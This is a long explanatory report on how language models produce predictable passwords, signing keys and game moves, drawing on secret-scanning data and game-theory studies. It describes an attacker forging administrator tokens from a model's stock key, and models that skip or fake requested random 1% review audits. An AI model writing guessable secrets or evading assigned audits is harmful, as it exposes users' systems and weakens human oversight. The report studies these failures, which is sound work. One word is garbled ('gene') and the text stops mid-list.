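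Many of these secrets were signing keys. After a user logs in, a web application often gives the browser a token that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key so that nobody else can alter it. Anyone who knows the key can make a valid token for any account. The Invicti researcher did this to get administrator access to one of the generated applications, in which GPT-5 had used its most common signing key.

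Invicti attributes the habit to training on public code, which contains many hardcoded example secrets. This is plausible, since these phrases are typical of tutorials, but Invicti did not test it. The set-up probably made the problem worse, because each model returned its files as text for a script to save and so couldn't run a generator. The model could still have written code that creates a key when the application first starts, or left the field blank. A coding agent with access to a computer can also run a generator itself, but Irregular's tests show that it doesn't always do so.

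An application with a phrase like this is weaker than one with a random-looking model-written password, but it is also easier to fix. A reviewer can spot an English phrase in a password field but can't tell by looking that a random-looking password is weak. Invicti's scanner also now checks for the common phrases.

### GitGuardian's scan of GitHub

GitGuardian has made the only large attempt to count model-written passwords in real code. It monitors public code on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing programs, for secrets that developers have left there by mistake. It compared 34 million passwords that appeared there between November 2025 and March 2026 with the Markov chains described earlier, its tables of which characters tend to follow which in each model's passwords.

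GitGuardian had built one chain for each selected model, one for each provider and one for all the sampled passwords together. For the scan it set strict thresholds:

- A model's own chain had to predict the password with more than 75% confidence.
- A provider's chain had to do so with more than 75% confidence.
- The general chain had to have a perplexity below 100. Perplexity measures how badly a chain predicts a string, and a value of 100 is as bad as choosing blindly among 100 characters at every step.

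The scan flagged about 28,000 passwords, or 0.08% of the total, which is roughly one in 1,200. New ones appeared at a steady average of 1,500 a week. GitGuardian attributed them to these providers:

| Provider | Passwords | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7,951 | 28% |
| Qwen | 6,643 | 24% |
| Google | 3,184 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 2,812 | 10% |
| Amazon | 2,661 | 9% |
| Mistral | 1,710 | 6% |
| Meta | 1,498 | 5% |
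| Cohere | 1,405 | 5% |
| DeepSeek | 182 | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | 91 | 0.3% |

Most of the passwords were in JSON files, which store data and settings as text, but a significant share were in source code and configuration files. GitGuardian also found 1,800 .env files containing at least one of the passwords. A .env file holds settings that a program reads when it starts. The secrets in these files included encryption keys, keys that protect the application and passwords for outside services.

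GitGuardian thinks the passwords got there in two ways. Some were in the address a program uses to log in to an existing web service or database, so a person must have asked a model for the password and then used it, unless an agent had set up the service. Others were in files for Terraform, a tool that creates servers from written descriptions. Some of those came from commits (saved sets of changes to a project) made by an agent, which had probably chosen the password on its own.

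### How far to trust the count

The count of 28,000 could be too high. The scan flagged only one password in 1,200, so if it wrongly flagged one ordinary password in 2,400, half of the 28,000 would be mistakes. GitGuardian did not publish an error rate for ordinary passwords. It reports that the general chain's surprise was on average half as high for model-written passwords as for random or ordinary ones, but we can infer little from an average about the rare exceptions among 34 million strings.

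The 75% thresholds may also offer less protection against false matches than they appear to. If the confidence figure compares the models only with each other, a password that no model wrote can still match one model much better than the rest. Separating model-written passwords from others would then depend mostly on the perplexity limit of 100. A chain that treated all 95 printable characters as equally likely would have a perplexity of 95 on any string, so every string would fall under that limit. GitGuardian's chain expects particular sequences, so most random strings probably have a much higher perplexity.

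Models almost certainly wrote some of the flagged passwords. Irregular searched GitHub for two short fragments that models often produce and found dozens of matches, including some in test code and setup instructions. One of the fragments is six characters long, so it is unlikely to appear even once in 34 million random passwords.

There are also several reasons why the count could be too low:

- GitGuardian left out xAI's models, because their passwords resemble weak ones that people make up and would have caused false alarms. For the same reason, the scan would miss the word-based secrets that Invicti found.
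- The thresholds exclude model-written passwords that do not clearly match one model.
- Each model supplied only 200 samples. A model's favourites change with the request, and a password in a configuration file may look different from one in a chat. The two real examples that GitGuardian prints, like Irregular's MariaDB one, contain only letters and digits, whereas passwords from chats usually have symbols.
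- The scan covers public code only.

The split by provider is the least reliable part. Among passwords whose source GitGuardian knew, the method named the wrong provider for about a third, though the thresholds should reduce that share. Models from different companies also share some fragments, so Qwen's second place may partly reflect passwords from similar models. The Anthropic figure is probably the most reliable, because the average confidence for those passwords was 92%.

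GitGuardian also looked for direct evidence that agents had written the passwords. When Claude Code makes a commit itself, it can add a line naming Claude as co-author. Of the 8,700 commits with a password attributed to Anthropic, 41 had this line. GitGuardian takes this as proof that agents write passwords into code by themselves. It adds that the line is optional and doesn't appear when a person commits the agent's work.

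But 41 is a low number even allowing for that. GitGuardian's annual report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), counted 2.16 million commits with Claude Code as co-author in December 2025, and 1.94 billion public commits in the whole year. The December count is roughly 1% of a typical month's commits, so about 90 of any 8,700 commits should have had the co-author line. If agents working alone had written most of the flagged passwords, the line should have appeared even more often. More likely, people pasted in passwords from a chat or committed the agent's work themselves, or many of the flagged passwords are false alarms.

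GitGuardian sells tools that find secrets in code, and its post ends by recommending one for use with coding agents. Its conclusion that model-written passwords are not widespread is more convincing because it goes against the company's interest. The 34 million strings probably include many that only look like passwords, since the annual report, which filters these out, found fewer secrets of all kinds in the whole of 2025. But even if only a tenth of the strings were real passwords, and all the flagged ones were, the flagged share would be about 0.8%, so the conclusion would still hold.

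### Secrets in code that no model made up

Developers leave far more secrets in public code than models make up. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. That is about 550,000 a week, compared with the 1,500 a week that the scan attributed to models. In October, Arghire (2026) reported in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* that GitHub's public repositories (project folders) contained more than 500,000 working credentials. Developers had exposed roughly 200,000 of them after GitHub turned on push protection by default, which blocks uploads containing recognizable secrets.

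Once a secret is in public code, anyone can copy it, so it hardly matters how random it was. The scan is therefore mainly useful as a sample of what people and agents do where outsiders can't see. Predictability matters when the code is private, or when a developer has deleted the password from the code but still uses it. Hardcoded secrets are also more common in private code. In 2025, GitGuardian found at least one in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. Nobody has published a count of model-written passwords in private code.

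It is less clear whether coding agents make the general problem worse. According to GitGuardian's annual report, commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked a secret 3.2% of the time in 2025, against 1.5% for all public commits. The report also gives a monthly rate, which peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people. GitGuardian must have counted the two figures differently, because an annual average cannot be higher than the highest month. The fall is probably still real, and GitGuardian connects it with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as other commits for much of the year, so each had more room for a secret.

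*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's owners can accept or reject, from five agents and from people between December 2024 and July 2025. Hardcoded credentials appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Among the agents, Codex and Cursor had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and Claude Code had the highest, 3.3%. Claude Code's rate comes from only 241 pull requests, about eight of which contained credentials, and its pull requests were typically more than nine times as long as people's.

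Kraishan searched for text patterns, which can't distinguish a working password from a placeholder. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, examined 4,022 agent pull requests from the same collection, using two language models to flag secrets and then checking them by hand. Of 272 strings labelled as secrets, 74 were genuine. People working alongside the agents had introduced 50 of those, and the agents 24. Human reviewers and security tools missed 60 of the 74 before the code was merged.

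Most of these studies measure how often agents leak existing secrets, rather than how often models compose weak passwords. A model can't make up a working key for somebody else's service, because the service issues the key, so an agent that leaks one must have copied it. A model can compose a working secret only where the software accepts any value it is given, such as the password of a new database or the signing key of a new application. None of the three studies reports how many of its secrets were of this kind, so an agent that rarely leaks keys may still compose weak passwords, and vice versa.

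Model-written passwords are also harder for scanners to handle than keys from well-known services. Those keys often have a fixed format, and a scanner can check with the service whether they still work. A database password has no fixed format and can't be checked this way. GitGuardian classes such strings as generic secrets, which made up about 45% of the secrets it found in 2025, and says security teams often give them low priority because no automatic check exists.

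Secrets also stay in use for years. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026, often because replacing a credential risks breaking whatever depends on it. If model-written passwords last as long, many that agents wrote in early 2026 will still protect databases in 2030, even if newer agents always use a random password generator.

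## Can models play games that require random moves?

Language models play games that require random moves badly unless something outside the model supplies the randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player loses because the opponent picks the move that beats the expected one. The opponent can test a guess on every move, whereas someone guessing a password needs a login page or a stolen file to test it. Businesses and governments can also lose by being predictable when they time sales or choose whom to audit, and companies are starting to hand such decisions to AI agents.

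### Matching pennies

The simplest game of this kind is matching pennies. Two players secretly choose heads or tails, then reveal their choices at the same time. Player 1 wins a point from Player 2 if the choices match and loses a point to Player 2 if they differ.

No fixed choice is safe in this game. If Player 1 always plays heads, Player 2 can play tails and win every round. The solution is a mixed strategy, which picks each move at random with a fixed probability. Suppose Player 1 plays heads with probability p. Player 2 then wins an average of 2p − 1 points per round by playing tails, and 1 − 2p by playing heads. One of these is positive unless p is one half, when both are zero. The same reasoning applies to Player 2. When both play 50–50, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

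A player can choose each move the right share of the time and still lose because the order is predictable. Someone who strictly alternates between heads and tails plays each half the time, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round after that.

### What an opponent can gain

A best response is the choice that earns the most against a given strategy. A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent earns by playing a best response to it than they would earn against equilibrium play. In matching pennies, a player who chooses heads 60% of the time has an exploitability of 0.2 points per round.

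Silva tested a small open model, Mistral v0.3, on two games in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024), with 1,000 runs for each prompt. When asked, the model correctly described the equilibrium of both games. The last column of this table is calculated from the shares Silva reported.

| Game | Prompt | Moves | Opponent's gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Just play | Heads 77.9%, tails 22.1% | 0.56 points |
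| Matching pennies | Play the equilibrium | Heads 81.6%, tails 18.4% | 0.63 points |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Just play | Rock 51.6%, paper 0%, scissors 48.4% | 0.48 points |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Play the equilibrium | Rock 6.7%, paper 18.7%, scissors 74.6% | 0.56 points |

Telling the model to play the equilibrium made it easier to beat in both games. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to either set of habits is to play rock every time.

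Some researchers measure exploitability for both players at once. If A is the table of Player 1's payoffs and p and q are the two players' mixed strategies, it is

max (Aq) − min (pᵀA),

the best Player 1 could do against q minus the worst Player 2 could inflict on p. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses this measure, which is zero only at an equilibrium. In its tests, however, the models write down the probabilities for both players and never make a move.

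A player has to work out the right probabilities and then act on them. Silva's model had the knowing-doing gap described earlier. A player who chose moves by flipping a fair coin would also do badly if the right mix was 40–60.

### Choosing the probabilities

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested the two skills separately on six models. Three were open models: Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The others were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. To see whether the models could choose the right probabilities, Foster used a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, which the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had tried on people in 2001. The two players are called Row and Column. Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch. These are the prizes in one version:

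| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $800, Column $100 | Row $100, Column $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $100, Column $200 | Row $200, Column $100 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, even though the $800 payoff makes Top tempting. Row's probability of playing Top, p, has to make Column's expected payoffs from Left and Right equal. Column earns 100p + 200(1 − p) from Left and 200p + 100(1 − p) from Right, which are equal when p is one half. Row's $800 doesn't affect p because the calculation uses only Column's payoffs.

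Column must also mix so that Row earns the same from Top and Bottom. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns 800q + 100(1 − q) from Top and 100q + 200(1 − q) from Bottom, and these are equal when q is 1/8. So a bigger prize for Row should change how Column plays but not how Row plays.

Foster set the large prize at 2, 4 or 8 times the base prize and had each model play both roles. Each decision took place in a new conversation, against "another participant", and the prompt did not mention randomness. The table shows the results when the models reasoned before answering. Each percentage comes from 360 replies for Haiku, Luna and Gemini, and from 1,440 for the open models.

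| Model | Row plays Top, prize × 4 | Row plays Top, prize × 8 | Column plays Left, prize × 4 | Column plays Left, prize × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
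| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |

As Row, every model favored the move that could win its large prize. People do the same, and 96% of Goeree and Holt's participants chose Top when the prize was eight times as large. Raising all the prizes tenfold made little difference to the models' choices.

Most of the models had learned the theory. Foster read a random sample of replies, including 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku. Foster judged that the models worked out their own equilibrium mix correctly in 45 of these, but in all 48 they then argued for a single move. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 42% of its replies as Row when the prize was four times as large, so its training data probably described the experiment.

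Choosing Top can be reasonable. When the prize is eight times as large, Top earns more than Bottom if Column plays Left more than one time in eight, and many real opponents might do that. Several Gemma and Gemini replies included this argument. But Gemini's assumptions in the two roles contradict each other. As Row, it chose Top on the assumption that Column would play Left often enough, while as Column, it always played Right on the assumption that Row would go for the large prize. If Gemini played itself with a base prize of $100, Row would earn about $101 per game instead of the equilibrium $187.50.

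Haiku's play as Column looks closest to equilibrium, but its replies do not suggest that it was deliberately randomizing. In the sampled replies that chose Right, it picked the move with the higher equilibrium probability. In those that chose Left, it treated the two moves as equally good for itself and picked the one with the higher combined earnings. How often it chose Left depended on which argument it happened to reach. That share hardly changed when the prize doubled from four to eight times the base, although the equilibrium share halves.

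### Why a 50% share can be misleading

When the large prize was only twice the base prize, the equilibrium was for both players to choose each move half the time. All six models seemed to play it almost perfectly, choosing Top between 48.9% and 50.3% of the time as Row.

They almost always chose whichever move the prompt listed first. Gemma did this in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, Qwen in 1,432 and Nemotron in 1,438. The other three models did it in at least 348 of 360. Foster had written 12 versions of each prompt, which used different letters for the moves and listed Top first in half the versions. This method, called counterbalancing, keeps a preference for a letter or a position from looking like a strategy. A model that always picks the first option therefore plays Top in half of its replies, and an opponent who knows the order of the list can predict nearly every move these models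 make.

Nemotron's 47% as Column came about in the same way, because it chose the first-listed move in 95.5% of its replies in that role. Foster's results are a warning about studies that report only overall shares, and about studies that use a single prompt, which would have shown nearly 100% for one move.

To measure the cost of these habits, Foster divided the replies to each prompt into two halves, used one half to choose the opponent's best move, and tested that move on the other half. On average, the opponent earned more than its equilibrium payoff by these amounts:

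- 16% against Gemini.
- 22% to 26% against Qwen, Luna, Gemma and Haiku.
- 56% against Nemotron.

For Haiku, Luna and Gemini, the opponent had seen only five replies to each prompt. Nemotron's figure is probably so high because of how it played as Column. When the prompt listed Left first, Nemotron usually played it, so an opponent who played Top would win the large prize almost every time. Foster also let the models request random numbers, which reduced the opponent's gains.

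Haiku and Flash are their companies' cheaper lines, so more capable models might choose better. But in an older study, Yang and Zhang gave five models, including the larger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a matching pennies game in which the matching player should choose heads 40% of the time. The models could work out the 40% rate in their reasoning but did not follow it when they played.

They did worse when Yang and Zhang presented a similar game as a business decision. A start-up has to launch either a luxury or an affordable product, and an established rival wants to make the same choice to drive it out of the market. The start-up earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the rival matches it. In equilibrium it should choose luxury 60% of the time. In the reply that Yang and Zhang reproduce, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose luxury, reasoning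 that the rival would expect the start-up to go for the $15 million and would block that option. A rival that anticipated this reasoning would choose luxury too, and the start-up would earn nothing.

### Acting on stated probabilities

Foster's other task had no opponent or prizes. The prompt gave the model two letters and told it to choose one of them with a stated probability, so the model did not have to work out a strategy. The table shows how often each model chose that letter when it reasoned before answering.

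| Stated probability | Haiku | Luna | Gemini | Gemma | Qwen | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 33% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 50% | 63% | 84% | 51% | 70% | 77% | 90% |
| 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Yang and Zhang found the same step at 50% in 2025, and it appears here in newer models with more replies per probability. Across all the unequal probabilities, Haiku, Luna and Gemini together chose the less likely letter 6 times in 2,880 decisions, when they should have chosen it about 500 times. Gemini's 51% at even odds also comes from averaging over the two counterbalanced letter orders. It chose the named letter 35% of the time when the prompt listed that letter first and 67% when it came second.

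Jang and colleagues showed that GPT-4o uses the probabilities it is given but does not choose randomly according to them. Told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it always chose A, and when they swapped the percentages it switched to B. In another test, five options had probabilities of 50%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 50%. GPT-4o chose the first option in all 200 calls, so it avoided the three options with 0% probability but also never chose the fifth.

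The rule that a model picks the likeliest option is less accurate when there are three options. When Yang and Zhang asked models to answer "0" 50% of the time, "1" 40% and "2" 10%, the share of "0" answers ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model.

Reasoning does not reliably help. Qwen's average error across Foster's nine probabilities was 9 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18 when it reasoned first. Reasoning reduced Nemotron's error from 30 to 19 points, mainly because its immediate answers favoured whichever letter the prompt named, even when the stated probability was 1%.

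Many replies also described an imaginary draw, such as a die landing on a particular number, but nothing makes an imaginary die land on each side equally often. Foster's keyword search found such draws in 65% of Gemma's replies and 82% of Nemotron's. Yet Gemma never chose the less likely letter in 3,840 decisions with unequal probabilities.

### Showing a model its earlier choices

A model might even out its answers if it can see its earlier choices, as models do within a single response. Foster tested this by having each model make ten decisions in a row, with its previous choices listed in the prompt. At a stated probability of 50%, the overall shares of five of the six models moved to between 49% and 55%. The models did this mostly by alternating. They changed letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent who guessed that the model would switch would usually be right.

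The sequences were also too regular. Ten fair coin flips give exactly five heads about a quarter of the time, so about 12 of Gemma's 48 sequences should have had five of each letter, but all 48 did. At a stated probability of one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, when random choices would give about 12. Near the end of such a sequence, an opponent could work out the remaining moves by counting.

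Haiku, Luna and Gemini hardly used the list when the probabilities were unequal and still chose the likelier letter almost every time.

Yang and Zhang had seen the same quota-filling when models wrote ten answers in one response. They asked for "1" with a probability of 15%. A random source would give exactly one "1" in ten answers about 35% of the time, but most models did this much more often. Qwen 3 almost always gave none.

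### Guarding four servers

Gu and colleagues turned the problem into a security task in which a model acts as a patrol and inspects one of four servers, A, B, C or D, on each request. An attacker chooses one server, and the attack fails only if the patrol inspects that server. The prompt told the model to select each server with equal probability so that an attacker who adapts could not exploit it. The task therefore again tests only whether the model can act on probabilities it has been given.

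If the patrol inspects the servers with probabilities p_A, p_B, p_C and p_D, the attacker's best response is to attack the server with the lowest probability, which succeeds with probability 1 − min p. Inspecting all four servers with equal probability limits the attacker's success rate to 75%. No other policy can lower it further, because at least one server must have an inspection probability of 25% or less.

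Gu and colleagues made 1,024 separate calls to each of three Gemini models. The last column converts their success rates into attacks stopped.

| Patrol | Attacker's success rate | Attacks stopped per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal inspection | 75% | 250 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.9% | 1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected C in 70% of the calls and B in almost all the others, so A and D were practically unguarded.

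The whole loss comes from predictability. An attacker who picked a server at random would succeed 75% of the time against any of these patrols, because the four inspection probabilities always add up to 1. The higher rates apply to an attacker who knows the patrol's habits from watching it or from running the same model. Gu and colleagues calculated these rates from the models' choices and did not run an attacker, but an attacker would need few observations to notice that nobody ever inspects server D.

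### Rock-paper-scissors

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* tested models against the toughest kind of opponent, a program that read the model's probabilities before each move and played whatever beat its most likely choice. The models were Llama 3.1 and four versions of it with different post-training, in two sizes, and each played 500 games of ten rounds. A perfectly random player would lose a third of its rounds. The larger base model lost 49%, and Meta's own post-trained version of it lost 67%.

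The gap was wider in a hide-and-seek game with seven hiding places, where the program should find a random player about 14% of the time. It found the larger base model 25% of the time and Meta's post-trained version 69% of the time. All the post-trained models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. A real opponent usually can't read a model's probabilities, but anyone can download an open model such as Llama and read them.

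Other studies used opponents that follow simple rules, to see whether models adapt. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, play 50-round matches against two bots and compared them with people in earlier experiments. Both bots followed their rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss:

- The "stay" bot repeated its move after winning. After losing, it switched to the move that beats its last one.
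- The "downgrade" bot switched after winning to the move that its last one beats. After losing, it repeated its move.

People beat the stay bot by an average of 2.0 rounds and the downgrade bot by 6.4. The models beat the stay bot by 4.5 rounds but lost to the downgrade bot by 6.4.

A single habit probably explains both results. After a loss, many of the models switched to the move that their last one beats, often more than 60% of the time. Suppose a model plays rock, loses to paper and then switches to scissors. The stay bot usually plays paper again and loses, while the downgrade bot usually switches to rock and wins, and the same thing then happens in the next round. If so, the models beat the stay bot only because their habit happened to work against it. Zheng and colleagues found that this habit hardly changed from one bot to the other, while people adjusted their play. Each model played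 only three matches against each bot, so the results for individual models are rough.

Newer models are much better at spotting patterns. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) had models play 300-round games against 15 bots and compared them with 411 people who had played the same bots. Against bots with fixed rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, mostly because they found the patterns sooner. The smaller GPT-OSS-120B got worse as the games went on. All the players did about as well as chance against the most complex of the fixed-rule bots, and they generally did worse against bots that learned from their opponent's moves.

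Wang and colleagues mostly measured how well models exploit predictable opponents, not how hard the models are to exploit. They also wrote programs to predict each player's next move, and for both people and models these programs did substantially better than assuming that all three moves were equally likely. This does not prove that the models played badly, because the best play against a predictable bot is itself predictable. But it does mean that a player can be good at finding patterns in an opponent's moves and still have plenty of patterns in its own moves.

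### People mix badly too

People are also poor at playing randomly, so holding models to the equilibrium may seem unfair. In rock-paper-scissors, people favour rock on the first move, and many repeat a move after winning and change it after losing. Zheng and colleagues found that the previous result affected the next move in 36 of 90 people (40%) and 63 of 126 model runs (50%), which is not a large difference.

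How people compare with models depends on the task. When people are told the odds, they tend to match them, choosing a 70% option about 70% of the time, while the models in Foster's study nearly always chose the likelier option. Experience also seems to help people. Foster cites studies in which tennis players and footballers taking penalties, who play such games often and for high stakes, came closer to the equilibrium than participants in laboratory experiments.

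Models might also improve with practice, but most of the tests above gave them little chance to. Foster's game was a single decision, and the other task listed earlier choices without showing whether the model had won or lost. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested repeated play in a game based on an old Chinese story about horse racing. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players secretly choose a horse they have not yet used, and the faster one wins the point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, though that is not obvious.

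Before each round, a program drew one of the remaining horses at random and showed it to the model, which could use it or choose another. The models therefore only had to decide whether to use a random choice, not generate one. Each pair of models played ten tournaments under each of three prompts. Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, which Yang classed as weak, made their own choices under every prompt. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to accept the random horse when playing each other, provided the prompt stated that random choice was the equilibrium. Against the weak models, these three models chose for themselves and exploited their opponents' patterns, which is sensible as long as the opponent does not adapt.

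In a trial, a person who knew no game theory started with clever-looking plans, such as sacrificing slow horses to use up the opponent's fast ones, and kept losing. After several rounds, the player began choosing horses with a method based on prime numbers, and the results evened out. The trial is too small to prove much, but it shows a player learning from losses to use an outside source of randomness. The strong models mostly did this when the prompt gave them the answer.

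Models can also play somewhat more randomly when prompted to write out a random-looking string before choosing a move. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) found that this helped a model defend itself against a strong rock-paper-scissors opponent. It is still unknown whether models would learn to play less predictably just from losing to an opponent that keeps adapting.

Even if people and models were equally bad at mixing their moves, the models' habits would be easier to exploit, just as their favourite numbers are easier to guess. In laboratory games, a group's combined choices often come close to the equilibrium even though individuals' choices do not, because people have different habits. Zheng and colleagues found several strategies among people but one dominant habit among models. Foster points out that an opponent who has learned to beat one copy of a model could use the same knowledge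 against other copies in similar situations.

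## What happens when many agents choose at random from the same information?

Agents can each choose at the right rate and still fail as a group. Suppose four copies of a model should each act a third of the time. If they choose independently, usually one or two of them act, and all four make the same choice in only (1/3)⁴ + (2/3)⁴ ≈ 21% of cases. If they all apply the same rule to the same information, all four act together a third of the time and none of them acts the rest of the time. Each copy acts a third of the time either way, so checking the average rate would not reveal the difference.

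The difference shows up in how much the group's behaviour varies. Let n be the number of agents, p the probability that each one acts, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' choices, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The variance of the share that acts is

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

When each agent picks an option with probability p, the variance of the share that pick it is p(1 − p) if their choices match perfectly, whatever the group's size. If their choices are independent, the variance shrinks as the group grows, so perfect matching makes it 4 times as large for 4 agents and 100 times as large for 100.

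### Four agents and one identifier

Ezaki and colleagues tested whether this happens with six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent had to decide whether to take part in a task without communicating with the others. The group's loss was (f − q)², where f was the share of agents that took part and q was a target share, such as one third. The agents were not told to choose at random, but doing so is sensible when they cannot agree on roles. With a target of one third, four agents that each take part independently a third of the time have an average loss of 0.056. If exactly one took part, the loss would be only 0.007, but the agents were not told which of them that should be.

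The prompt also gave each agent an identifier, a random 128-bit number in a field called "agent_id". When they reasoned before answering, all the models used it to decide whether to take part. When the target was one third, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini Flash models mostly took part if the identifier was in the lowest third of its range. GPT-5.4 mini tended to take part if the identifier was divisible by 3. GPT-6 Luna mixed the two rules, and Claude Sonnet 5 used divisibility mainly when the target was one third. The three models that were also run without reasoning followed neither rule in those runs.

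This is a clever solution if every agent has its own random identifier, because the rule then produces about the right rate. But the choice is nearly fixed once the model has seen the identifier. When the researchers repeated a prompt, the Sol and Gemini models gave the same answer 78% to 92% of the time, compared with about 50% for independent draws.

Ezaki and colleagues then formed groups of four agents from Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Luna, with 64 groups per condition and a target of one third. A group was "unanimous" if all four agents took part or none did.

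| Identifiers in the group | Sol: took part | Sol: unanimous | Gemini: took part | Gemini: unanimous | Luna: took part | Luna: unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different random one for each agent | 36% | 13% | 30% | 20% | 36% | 14% |
| One random identifier for all four | 36% | 91% | 32% | 88% | 36% | 33% |
| Different ones with the same timestamp | 95% | 78% | 93% | 73% | 42% | 11% |
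| None | 24% | 39% | 0% | 100% | 11% | 64% |

With a shared identifier, Sol and Gemini took part at close to the target rate, but 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous. Independent agents with the same participation rates would have been unanimous 19% and 22% of the time. The average loss was 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, more than three times that of independent agents. If nobody had taken part, the loss would have been lower, at 0.11.

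Identical prompts alone do not explain this for Sol. Its agents also had identical prompts when there was no identifier, and their 39% unanimity was close to the 33% expected by chance at their participation rate. When there was no identifier, Gemini never took part. In an earlier trial, summaries of its reasoning often included the argument that identical agents with identical prompts would all choose alike, so it was better for nobody to take part than for everybody to. That argument is reasonable for an agent that cannot randomize.

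The timestamped identifiers caused a different failure. Version 7 UUIDs begin with their creation time in milliseconds since 1970. The time field has room for about 8,900 years, and fewer than 57 have passed, so every identifier created today is in the lowest 1% of the range. Sol and Gemini treated these identifiers as numbers below one third, so nearly all their agents took part. The loss was almost seven times that of independent agents. A check of the average rate would catch this failure, but not the one caused by a shared identifier.

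To confirm the timestamp was responsible, the researchers gave single agents identifiers dated 2016, 2026 and 2036 and set targets between 1/220 and 1/120. Sol took part in 95% of the cases where the rule predicted it and in 0.5% of the others. With the usual hyphens in the identifiers, the first rate fell to 38%, so the rule depends on formatting that a person would consider irrelevant.

### Changing the label and the instructions

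The models relied on the identifier less when its field was also renamed "record_id", which does not suggest that the number belongs to the agent. Sol's groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous 59% of the time, compared with 19% expected, while Gemini's agents mostly stopped taking part. When the prompt gave each agent its own agent identifier as well as a shared record identifier, the agents used their own, and the loss stayed near that of groups with private identifiers. In practice, agents working on the same support ticket or software issue normally see the same number.

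Asking agents to choose independently only partly solves the problem. Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence telling each agent to take part with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others. Sharing an identifier had raised the loss by 0.17 for both models, and the new sentence reduced that increase to 0.12 for Sol and 0.06 for Gemini. However, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with 18% and 40% expected. Without any identifier, the same sentence led Sol to take part in only 3% of answers and Gemini in none. This matches Foster's finding that models told to choose with unequal probabilities nearly always pick the likelier option.

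### Choosing 1% of requests for review

The customer-request test described earlier comes from the same study, and its prompt did ask for a random 1%. Four models each handled the same 1,008 requests, one at a time, so each should have sent about 10 to review.

| Model | Sent to review |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 |

Sol came close to the target only by using the identifiers to choose requests, as described earlier. Other people can compute that selection, so it is not a random audit. The other three models mostly did not carry out the policy. A random 1% selection would leave all 1,008 requests unreviewed only about once in 25,000 attempts. Of the reasoning summaries Gemini returned, 95% mentioned automatic approval as the default or most likely answer, a pattern similar to that of the models that never chose the less likely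 gene.

When the requests had no identifiers, the four models sent none of them to review in 384 answers. They also sent none when the prompt told them not to use the identifier or any other part of the request. The models apparently had no other source of randomness, although all four followed a random number almost perfectly when the request included one.

### The predictions that failed

Ezaki and colleagues fixed 89 predictions before collecting the data, and 21 of them failed:

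- Four said that the Sol and Gemini settings would follow the "lowest part of the range" rule at every target. The rule broke down when the target was one half.
- One said that Luna would rely on divisibility, but it mixed two rules.
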